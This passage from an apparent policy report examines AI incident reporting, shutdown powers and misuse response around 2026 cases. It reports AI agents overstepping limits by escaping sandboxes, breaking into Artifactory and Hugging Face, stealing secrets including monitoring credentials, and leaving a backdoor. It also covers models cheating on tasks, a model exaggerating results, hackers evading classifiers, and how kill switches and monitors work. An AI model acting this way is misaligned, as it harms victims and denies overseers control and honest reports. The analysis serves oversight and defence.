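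News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson on 7 September as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to be a report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had formally reported only the Hugging Face incident, not the wiki or RubyGems incidents. Euractiv is probably right, because its article is later and more specific, and the spokesperson could have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

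The EU's main advantage over California is its power to investigate after a report arrives. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and commission an independent evaluation of its models, with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incomplete information, The Next Web reports. In October the AI Office used some of these powers. It judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information on their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on Euronews. The European definition is about as unclear as the Californian one, but that matters less when the regulator can ask follow-up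 questions.

Article 73 would not have applied to the breach, but it will matter once developers' models are inside medical devices and hiring software. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to notify a national authority of a serious incident, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A company that built its product on someone else's model may need the developer's records to establish this link.

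### Incidents that developers notice late

Each of these deadlines starts only when a company knows about an incident. The agents on the German wiki wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch them. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false tip from one of its models within days or weeks of detecting it, but more than two months after the model sent it. California's 15-day limit would have made little difference, because almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

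Some developers have also been slow to report incidents they knew about. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

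SB 53 wouldn't have helped the victims in these cases, because its reporting section doesn't require a developer to tell the people its model has harmed. California's data breach law requires disclosure, but it applies to the company that was hacked, and most of the known attacks by agents didn't expose personal data.

An outsider who suspects that a frontier model caused an incident can report it to Cal OES or to the developer. Members of the public can submit critical safety incidents through the same Cal OES portal that developers use, though the agency only has to review the developers' reports. Hugging Face could have filed a report on 16 July, but it would have had to leave out the names of the model and the developer. It would probably have done better to contact developers directly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that each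 developer set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents and send information. Hugging Face could have used such a channel to send the server name that its investigators had found.

### What the federal government has asked for

The White House took up incident reporting in October. It had just set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and several other unintended actions by its models. Hoefer recounts that the task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

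No statute clearly backs the "must" in this demand, though a developer that depends on the government's goodwill, or hopes to sell to the Pentagon, may well comply. But companies can't plan for a deadline of "immediately". The task force also has a wide range of incidents in mind, including jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its safeguards. Michael's process will need a severity threshold because users jailbreak models all the time.

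The three agencies published the *Key Practices* a day after news of Michael's assignment. Three of its ten voluntary practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document is much broader than the state laws because a control incident can happen during training or testing, and doesn't have to hurt anyone or even reach anyone outside the company. Developers can also report near misses to the agencies.

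Applying the guidance to OpenAI's record from before the breach shows the difference. On 8 May an agent attacked the company's Artifactory server to get an internet connection and failed, which was at least a near miss. By 26 May agents had got onto the internet against OpenAI's rules, and an internal team saw it. That looks like a control incident on any reading. If the guidance had existed then and OpenAI had followed it, federal officials could have heard about the problem some six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't require a report then or later.

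But OpenAI might not have sent such a report. Its incident-response leaders didn't know about the message board in early July, although its on-call staff had identified it. A duty to tell the government works only if the people who see an incident tell the people who file the reports. To address this, the *Key Practices* recommends that developers define in advance what counts as a control incident or near miss, score each one for severity, and hold drills that include the reporting.

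Federal arrangements are also unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### Should developers have to report more?

In September, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the most detailed plan for changing the laws, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The plan would require independent investigations of the more serious cases, specify which data developers must preserve, and require better ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it. GovAI also wants governments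 to test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

Arnold and Llerena would change the trigger for reporting so that it depends on how much an event would teach the government about the risks. Developers would then have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone got hurt. Regulators could adjust the details by rule, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine the next. They would also have investigative powers to get facts that the reporting forms don't cover.

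OpenAI has asked for some of this too. In August it called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require developers to strengthen cybersecurity and to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing.

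All of these proposals could produce more reports than an agency can handle. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as a near miss, developers could file a very large number of reports, and Cal OES has to review every critical safety incident report that a developer files. This is a good reason to define near misses carefully, but there are also ways to reduce the load. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers rapidly report only a small subset of severe incidents, and report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, considers how governments can use mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. It would be sensible to require reports of control incidents and leave most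 near misses to the voluntary channel, at least until officials know how many there are.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals would push costs onto smaller developers and give the established companies a regulatory "moat", though he allowed that the protections might be needed anyway. Most of the expense would come from watching the agents closely enough to have something to report, since filing a report costs almost nothing. OpenAI says that its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives it a motive to see its competitors pay for the same thing. But training a frontier model costs so much that few of the companies affected will be small, and a developer that can't afford to watch its agents has a weak case for an exemption.

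The last objection is that reports might leak. A candid report could describe an unrepaired flaw in widely used software or how an agent escaped its sandbox, and a state agency that collected many such reports would attract hackers. Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets and about giving plaintiffs a record of what the company knew and when. Developers could leave technical details out of the first notice and supply them later under tighter security. But confidentiality can also hinder the response to an incident. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws already restrict what a state may share from developers' assessments of internal use, so a surprising finding could stay in a state agency that lacks the expertise to act on it.

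The case for wider reporting seems stronger than the objections, mainly because present laws collect so little information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI's risks for future policy. It recommends that the state ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law can't generate much of that evidence if it doesn't cover the best-known incident of the year.

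Lawmakers have enacted very little of this. At the end of November, the three state laws still used the same definition, which the breach didn't clearly meet. The task force's demand and the *Key Practices* go further but aren't binding. Companies have also made promises. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster, and six large companies signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

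One provision of SB 53 could give the federal guidance some force. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer may then declare that it will follow that document instead. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law. But opting in is voluntary, and few companies would swap a duty that hardly ever applies for one that would have required OpenAI to notify the government in May.

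## Stopping the system, and deciding on the company's word

Once a government or a victim learns of an incident, they will want someone to stop the model. There are narrow and broad ways to do this, and the developer controls most of them.

| Step | What it stops | Who can take it | What it costs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a run | One agent, or one batch of agents | The developer's staff | Almost nothing |
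| Block a type of job | Every run of a certain test or task, including new ones | The developer's staff | Researchers lose that line of work |
| Cut network access | Contact between the agents and everything else | The developer; a victim or cloud company can do it on its own side | Harmless jobs that need the network fail too |
| Withdraw a product | Customers' use of the model | The developer, and any cloud company that resells the model | Every business that built on the model loses service |
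| Lock the weights | All use of the model, and any further training of it | Whoever stores the copies, normally the developer | The same, and investigators can't rerun the model |
| Cut off computing power | Everything on the affected machines | The owner of the data centre | Other models and other customers go down as well |

If the model is internal, the first three steps disrupt the public very little. Withdrawing a product is much more disruptive, because a hospital that built its record-keeping on the model loses it immediately through no fault of its own. Withdrawal is least disruptive before a launch, when no customer depends on the model yet. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its instructions, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security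 concerns*.

A model can't run without machines, but cutting off its computing power may be difficult. Stan (2026) passes on the warning in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers design to have no single point of failure, and that the developer may not control all of them. An official who wanted to shut a model down would first have to find out how many data centres were running it.

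### What OpenAI shut down in July

OpenAI went through most of these steps in ten days. After the alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs. In that time the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's storage, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alarms, so a slow response can make the next alarm less reliable.

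Ending the runs was not enough, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind. The agents that took control of Artifactory on 19 July ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but they regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. So in the first hours of 20 July, responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

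Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and initially denied them all outgoing network access. It also paused any research run of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This must have stopped a lot of harmless research, but OpenAI didn't yet know which jobs were harmless. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly.

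OpenAI says that by 23 July all jobs using the prototype's family of models "were reported shut down" and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of the models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop after the earlier shutdown. Perhaps that shutdown didn't cover the derived models.

On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which probably explains why people missed it. Training a model produces many checkpoints, and researchers copy them and build on them, so "the model" is a collection of files in different places. OpenAI has since moved this family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their old locations and begun changing the encryption keys.

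There is no sign that the leftover checkpoint did any harm, or that anyone at OpenAI lied about it. But if a minister had phoned on 24 July to ask whether the models were off, the company would have mistakenly said yes.

The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a public product and stayed available. OpenAI had a fair argument for keeping it available, because the model ran in the attack without the instructions and safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task, adding the public product's software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI ran this test itself and chose what to measure. A regulator deciding in July whether to let the product stay on sale would not have had even these results.

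### The 30-minute rule and the 35-second switch

OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. In August the company announced a rule that would have made it harder to do that. The monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

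This rule is useful because uncertainty leads to a stop. Responders would need a reason to let the run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to end it. The monitoring does require considerable computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the amount used by the work being monitored.

The company failed to follow the rule in a serious incident on 20 September. During a training run, an agent found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Reaching the internet from a closed sandbox seems to be the kind of breach the rule covers, so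 the run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allows.

OpenAI stopped much more of its work than it had in July. It suspended training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models, and decided to abandon the model involved and start a new training run, as TechSpot describes in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The pause began within a week of the incident, and OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, as Beaumont reported. The company would therefore judge for itself when it had done enough.

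In November the company introduced a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how it tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains the mechanism. A job has to keep requesting permission to use the model. To stop it, the monitoring system or a responder marks the job's identity number as terminated, and the machines that run the model reject its next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily and take a little while to expire. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the machines reject every request until it works again.

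This is an improvement because an agent can't keep itself running by disabling the switch. The switch already covers all research on frontier models. OpenAI handles its public products separately, which makes sense because a fault in the switch would otherwise cut off all its customers at once.

But the 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to stop the job, and on 27 June the responders decided not to stop it. A faster switch might have helped in September, if a broken mechanism rather than hesitation caused the delay.

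The switch also acts only on the model. During the July breach, agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had cut the agents off, the program would have received no more commands, but it would have kept its access until Hugging Face removed it. Stolen passwords also keep working until someone changes them. So the victim has to do its own containment, and can't do it properly until the developer tells it what the agents took and where they left it.

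### Who may order a stop

Everything so far was voluntary, but Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. A developer that doesn't comply with a request faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident.

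The Commission would have trouble using this power in an emergency. An evaluation takes time, and before making a request the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which would likely take weeks. The power to withdraw or recall a model also applies only if the model is on the market. OpenAI's prototype was never on the market, so the Commission could have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol from European customers more easily than it could have stopped the prototype, which did most of the damage.

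In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power that covers internal models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer would get a quick hearing, and the government would have to prove its case there. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

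The bill has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

It would probably not have helped in July anyway. The bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is about as high as SB 53's. A secretary could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might do something on that scale next, but would have struggled to show that the risk was "imminent". The secretary would also have to learn of the risk. The bill requires the very largest developers, roughly five companies, to hire an independent organisation that assesses them continually and must alert the secretary to such a risk within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers would file incident reports with an official who has no duty to pass them on. The bill also includes no power to demand documents, so the secretary would have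 to make the finding largely from what the company chose to provide.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. That conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, under which no one in the federal government except the Commerce Department, not even the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the shutdown switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September.

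California officials can't order a developer to stop a model, because nothing in SB 53 gives them that power. Stan reports that Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September directing officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and test it at intervals. But an order to state officials doesn't bind developers, and the state would presumably need a new statute to make them comply.

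### Who would carry out the order

If a government had the power to order a shutdown and used it, the order would go to the company's lawyers, who would pass it to the managers, and eventually an engineer would have to stop the right jobs on the right machines. No government has staff who could go into OpenAI and do this themselves. Outsiders wouldn't know which of the thousands of running jobs used the model, or have the credentials to end them.

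If the company refused, the government could fine it, prosecute it or go to the owner of the data centre. If the developer rents its computing power, the cloud company is the government's best fallback, because it can disconnect a customer's machines without understanding what runs on them. If the developer owns the data centre, officials might have to send the police or have the electricity cut. Either would also shut down everything else running there, very likely including products that millions of people use, and could wipe evidence from the machines' memory. A government would have to be quite confident in its judgement to do that. The threat might still be useful, since a company would much rather stop one model than have the whole data centre shut down.

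Refusal seems fairly unlikely from a large company with a lot to lose. An honest mistake is much more likely, and a fine doesn't prevent one. Between 23 and 29 July, OpenAI would have confirmed in good faith that it had obeyed an order to shut down the prototype's family of models, because it didn't know about the leftover checkpoint. An outside check on electricity or chip use wouldn't have found the checkpoint either, because the checkpoint was hardly doing anything.

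An order therefore needs to define "the model" as every checkpoint, copy and derived model, and to list every place where each is stored. Only the developer could write this list, and it would have to do so before an incident, since nobody compiles a reliable inventory during one. Regulators could require developers to keep such an inventory and could test it by occasionally picking a checkpoint at random and asking the company to show when that checkpoint last ran. This wouldn't be very expensive, and it would also help the company, which had difficulty finding its own models in July.

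The government could be mistaken too. Before OpenAI recognised its own agents, an official determined to act would have had to either shut down every frontier model or pick a suspect, and both would have been foolish.

### What a company's assurance is worth

Usually, then, the company will tell the government that the incident is under control, and the government will have to decide whether to believe it. A worked example with hypothetical numbers shows how much that assurance should count.

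Say that officials, before hearing from the company, put the chance that harm is continuing at 30%. The company says "contained" in 95% of the cases where that is true. It also says so in 50% of the cases where it's false, because it has missed something or is too optimistic. Imagine 2,000 incidents like this:

- In 1,400 of them the harm has stopped, and the company says "contained" in 1,330.
- In 600 the harm continues, and the company says "contained" in 300.

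So officials hear "contained" 1,630 times, and in 300 of those cases it is wrong. The chance that harm is continuing has fallen from 30% to about 18%. Written as a formula (this is Bayes' rule):

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.18

The company's assurance that an incident is over is informative only if the company rarely gives it while an incident is continuing. The company nearly always gives this assurance when the incident really is over, but that alone doesn't make it strong evidence.

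Now suppose independent investigators check the logs. They detect 80% of the incidents that are still live and raise a false alarm in 10% of those that aren't. Among the 1,630 cases, the investigators find no sign of a live incident in 1,197 of the 1,330 that are contained and in 60 of the 300 that aren't. So of the 1,257 cases they clear, a little under 5% are still live.

Officials also have to weigh the damage a shutdown would do. If a day's shutdown does a tenth as much damage as a day of continuing harm, and the shutdown works, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of continuing harm is above 10%. On the company's word alone, the chance is 18%, so they should order the shutdown. If a check then comes back clean, the chance falls to 5% and they should not. If the check finds something instead, the chance rises to 64% and they should stop the model. A clean check would be enough to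 rule out a shutdown even without the company's assurance, because it alone lowers the chance from 30% to about 9%.

But all of this depends on the check being independent, and it isn't independent if the company chose the data. In the 300 cases where the company says "contained" and is wrong, it will often be wrong because it doesn't know about some machine or copy of the model. It can't hand over logs from a machine it doesn't know about, so the investigators get logs only from the places where the company already looked, and find nothing wrong. In the worst case, the check would raise an alarm in only 10% of the live incidents, the same rate as when nothing is wrong. It would come back clean in 270 of the 300, and the chance that harm is continuing would still be 18%. The government would have learned nothing from the check, even if the investigators were excellent and the company honest.

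With these numbers, a partly compromised check still changes the decision if it detects more than about 56% of live incidents. But officials would have to know roughly how many it misses, and that is very hard to judge from data someone else selected. It helps if they choose the samples themselves or use records that the company doesn't control. In July, Hugging Face had such records, and so did the outside service where the agents stored their files.

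The numbers could easily be different in a real case. OpenAI twice believed it had dealt with the problem when it hadn't. The first time was in early July, when agents were back on the internet within two days of the repair, and the second involved the forgotten checkpoint. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often a company is wrong, but they suggest that 50% isn't an absurd guess for the chance that it gives an assurance when something is still running.

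The damage a shutdown does also varies enormously, and should probably affect the decision more than it usually does in public debate. Shutting down an unreleased research prototype for a day might do a hundredth as much damage as a day of the harm it is meant to prevent. The model should then stay off even after a clean check, because the remaining 5% probability is well above 1%. Shutting down a product that hospitals and banks depend on might do half as much damage as the harm, and then even the original 30% wouldn't justify it. So a government can reasonably insist on stopping an internal model on thin evidence, but should want much better evidence before stopping a public one. The FRONTIER Act would apply the same threshold to both.

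### Agreeing on triggers beforehand

Thresholds like these are hard to work out during an attack. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that everyone involved set them in advance. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them. Each plan would specify what triggers action, what the organisation will then do and which resources it has set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, a developer might count on its cloud company to cut off a model, but the cloud company might have no plan to do so.

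Large developers already have safety policies with triggers. Mengesha objects that these are internal and mostly govern when a company may release a model or continue developing it. In a crisis, each organisation would have to decide without knowing how the others were reasoning. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games, in which players must together contribute enough money to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapses when players don't know exactly where the threshold for disaster is, even if they want to cooperate.

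The registry could require a bond to stop companies from filing plans they don't intend to follow. A company would lose its bond if the trigger in its plan occurred and it did nothing. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to government contracts.

A plan of this kind might have prevented the July breach. If OpenAI had committed to stopping any test in which an agent reached a forbidden system, the on-call staff would have had to end the run on 27 June and investigate afterwards. A public commitment might also have reached people who didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May.

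The bond is the weak part of the proposal. Somebody has to establish that the trigger occurred, and in July all the evidence was in OpenAI's own logs. A company that would lose money by noticing a trigger has a reason not to look hard for one. It would make more sense for the company to forfeit the bond only if it hid a trigger or ignored one it had recorded, and to keep most of the money if it reported its own lapse. Companies will also resist precise triggers because, as Mengesha observes, vague ones give them more freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors.

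The most obvious reason not to make the triggers too sensitive is false alarms. An AI company runs so many jobs that even a small error rate would cause frequent stops. Mengesha warns that false positives erode a system's credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. Some engineers who lose a week's work to a false alarm will find a way to switch the alarm off.

A hasty shutdown can also hinder the people trying to contain the incident. Hugging Face used one AI model to detect the intruders and another to analyse what they had done. If a government had reacted to the news by suspending the most capable models everywhere, it could have deprived defenders of models they were using, while an attacker running an open-weight model on its own machines carried on. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's August pause held up safety research along with everything else, and the company had to prioritise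 that research when it began to restore jobs.

These drawbacks mostly come from the broader steps. Ending a suspicious test run after 30 minutes of doubt delays a few researchers, who can restart it if the alarm was false. Developers should therefore set very sensitive triggers for single runs and internal models. For a public product, the developer could plan to first switch off the ability involved, such as running code or browsing the web, and withdraw the whole product only if the harm continued. Customers would need to plan in advance for losing the model.

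## Responding when people misuse the model

When a person uses a model to do harm, the developer can close that person's accounts and leave the model running for everyone else. In principle, this makes misuse easier to stop than the July breach, but it can be harder to recognise. A bank that has lost its customer records may be able to tell how someone broke in, but not that the same person had asked an AI model about twenty other banks.

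The developer has the attacker's prompts and account details and the names of the targets, so it can link attacks on victims who have never heard of each other. But it often can't tell whether an attack worked, or what the attacker did with other companies' tools. A misuse investigation therefore needs the victims' records as well as the developer's.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

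Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as searching networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting through data. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests and didn't publish the underlying data, so the figure is best treated as rough. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared this arrangement to one person managing a team of ten.

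Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. It spent the next ten days working out the scale of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified the authorities, industry partners and, "as appropriate", the affected organisations. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

### Detecting a pattern and linking accounts

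One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity, and a person then investigated. Until then, the hackers had avoided detection by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and spreading them over many accounts. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They connected through a network that hid their location. Graham said Anthropic would have flagged them earlier if it had known they were in China, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

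A developer can link accounts like these by looking for things they share, such as payment details, network addresses, unusual instructions or a common target. Victims couldn't do this, and the police could do it only with the developer's records.

Stolen access makes linking much harder. Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. The account records would have led an investigator to an innocent customer, and banning that customer would have punished another victim. In such a case the developer should cancel the key and help the customer find out how it leaked.

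Outsiders sometimes notice misuse first. In early 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security came across a hacker's publicly readable conversations with Claude. They showed the hacker stealing 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. Gambit was lucky to find the conversations, since few hackers leave their transcripts in public.

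### Banning at once or continuing to watch

Once a developer has found a malicious account, it can ban the account immediately or let it run for a while to learn more. Watching may reveal other accounts, further targets and the tools the hackers use. A banned hacker may return under another name, and the developer then has to find them again. If it waits, it can ban every account in the group at once.

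Waiting is harder to justify here than when police tap a burglar's phone, because the developer's own model is doing the hacking. AI-assisted hackers also work very fast. In another case that Anthropic described in September, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A few days of observation could seriously harm victims who were never asked whether they accepted the risk.

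In 2025 Anthropic banned each of the hackers' accounts as it found them and kept investigating. The bans probably alerted the hackers, but they limited the damage, and the developer's stored logs should already contain much of what it would learn by watching longer. In 2026 Anthropic also banned the accounts of a group of Chinese-speaking hackers and added monitoring to catch them if they came back.

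Banning first seems like the right default. A developer could reasonably wait if it can block the harmful requests in the meantime or warn the targets in time for them to protect themselves. It should ask the authorities before waiting, because an intelligence agency may already be following the same group and the company has no way of knowing that.

After the bans, the developer can adjust its classifiers to catch similar behaviour. Anthropic did this in 2025 and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. But the hackers had posed as security testers, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many real testers. The safeguards on rented models blocked Hugging Face in a similar way in July. Looking for suspicious combinations of accounts and targets should cause fewer false alarms than blocking every request that mentions malicious code.

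### Warning the targets

A developer that warns a target can't always say whether the attack succeeded. During the 2025 campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. A transcript may therefore describe a theft that never took place, and the target's own logs are the best way to check.

The target may not find anything either. Gambit listed Mexico's national electoral institute and the state government of Jalisco among the victims of the Mexican breach. After the breach became public, the institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco denied that anyone had breached it. To settle such a disagreement, somebody has to compare the transcripts with the servers' logs. A warning should therefore include the times of the activity, the network addresses involved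 and any user accounts the hackers took over, so the target knows what to search for.

### The complaint about missing indicators

Security companies usually include indicators of compromise when they publish an investigation. These are traces, such as network addresses, website names and digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic's 2025 report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this to CyberScoop and added that the hackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Some researchers called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

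A month later, Graham testified that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with its partners, including other AI developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. That may have helped the partners, but other organisations still had no indicators to search for, and independent researchers couldn't check Anthropic's account.

Anthropic might have had good reasons to withhold the indicators. Publishing them tells hackers what to change, and this group mostly used open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, so the tools' fingerprints would have caused false alarms. The hackers' network addresses would still have been useful. The charge of fabrication seems too strong, since Graham repeated the main claims to Congress under oath. But he works for Anthropic, and his testimony doesn't replace evidence that others can examine.

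### The Russian campaign of 2026

Outsiders could check much more of a 2026 Russian espionage campaign, probably the best-documented misuse case of that year. The hackers used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to send guests malware. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*).

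Microsoft (2026) described the hotel attacks on 31 July, about six weeks before Anthropic's report. It had investigated from the victims' side and thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. It published 12 indicators and searches that companies could run on their own systems. Anthropic then added its own indicators.

| | Chinese campaign, 2025 | Russian campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | About 30 | More than 20 |
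| AI's share of the work | 80 to 90% of tactical work | No percentage given; the hackers used AI at every stage |
| Speed of detection | Within two weeks of the first confirmed attack | Not given |
| Time taken to ban accounts | Ten days, as Anthropic found them | Not given |
| Indicators made public | None | Published by Microsoft and Anthropic |
| Main public accounts | Anthropic's | Microsoft's and Anthropic's |

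Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the September report. Martin noted that the report included indicators, unlike similar reports from OpenAI, but gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. It also gave the public less information than the 2025 report did about how quickly Anthropic had acted. Microsoft dated the group's AI-assisted operations to February and described the intrusions as ongoing at the end of July. Without knowing when Anthropic detected the hackers and when it banned them, nobody outside can tell how much of that time they had access to Claude.

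Indicators also go out of date faster than they used to. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite the malware until it went undetected. A file's fingerprint no longer matches once the file has changed. Some of Microsoft's searches should last longer because they look for behaviour, such as a new file appearing just after a computer joins a public Wi-Fi network. It makes sense to share indicators within hours of finding them, and publish the polished report later.

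### What one company cannot see

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how people used Claude. The hacker in Mexico also used ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. Gambit said that ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the government's networks, while OpenAI said that its tools had refused. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reported that Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands on the government's computers. So Anthropic could have reconstructed much of the attack, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn where some of the plans came from.

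A banned hacker may just switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. If the hacker runs an open-weight model, the police have to work from the victims' records and whatever equipment they can seize.

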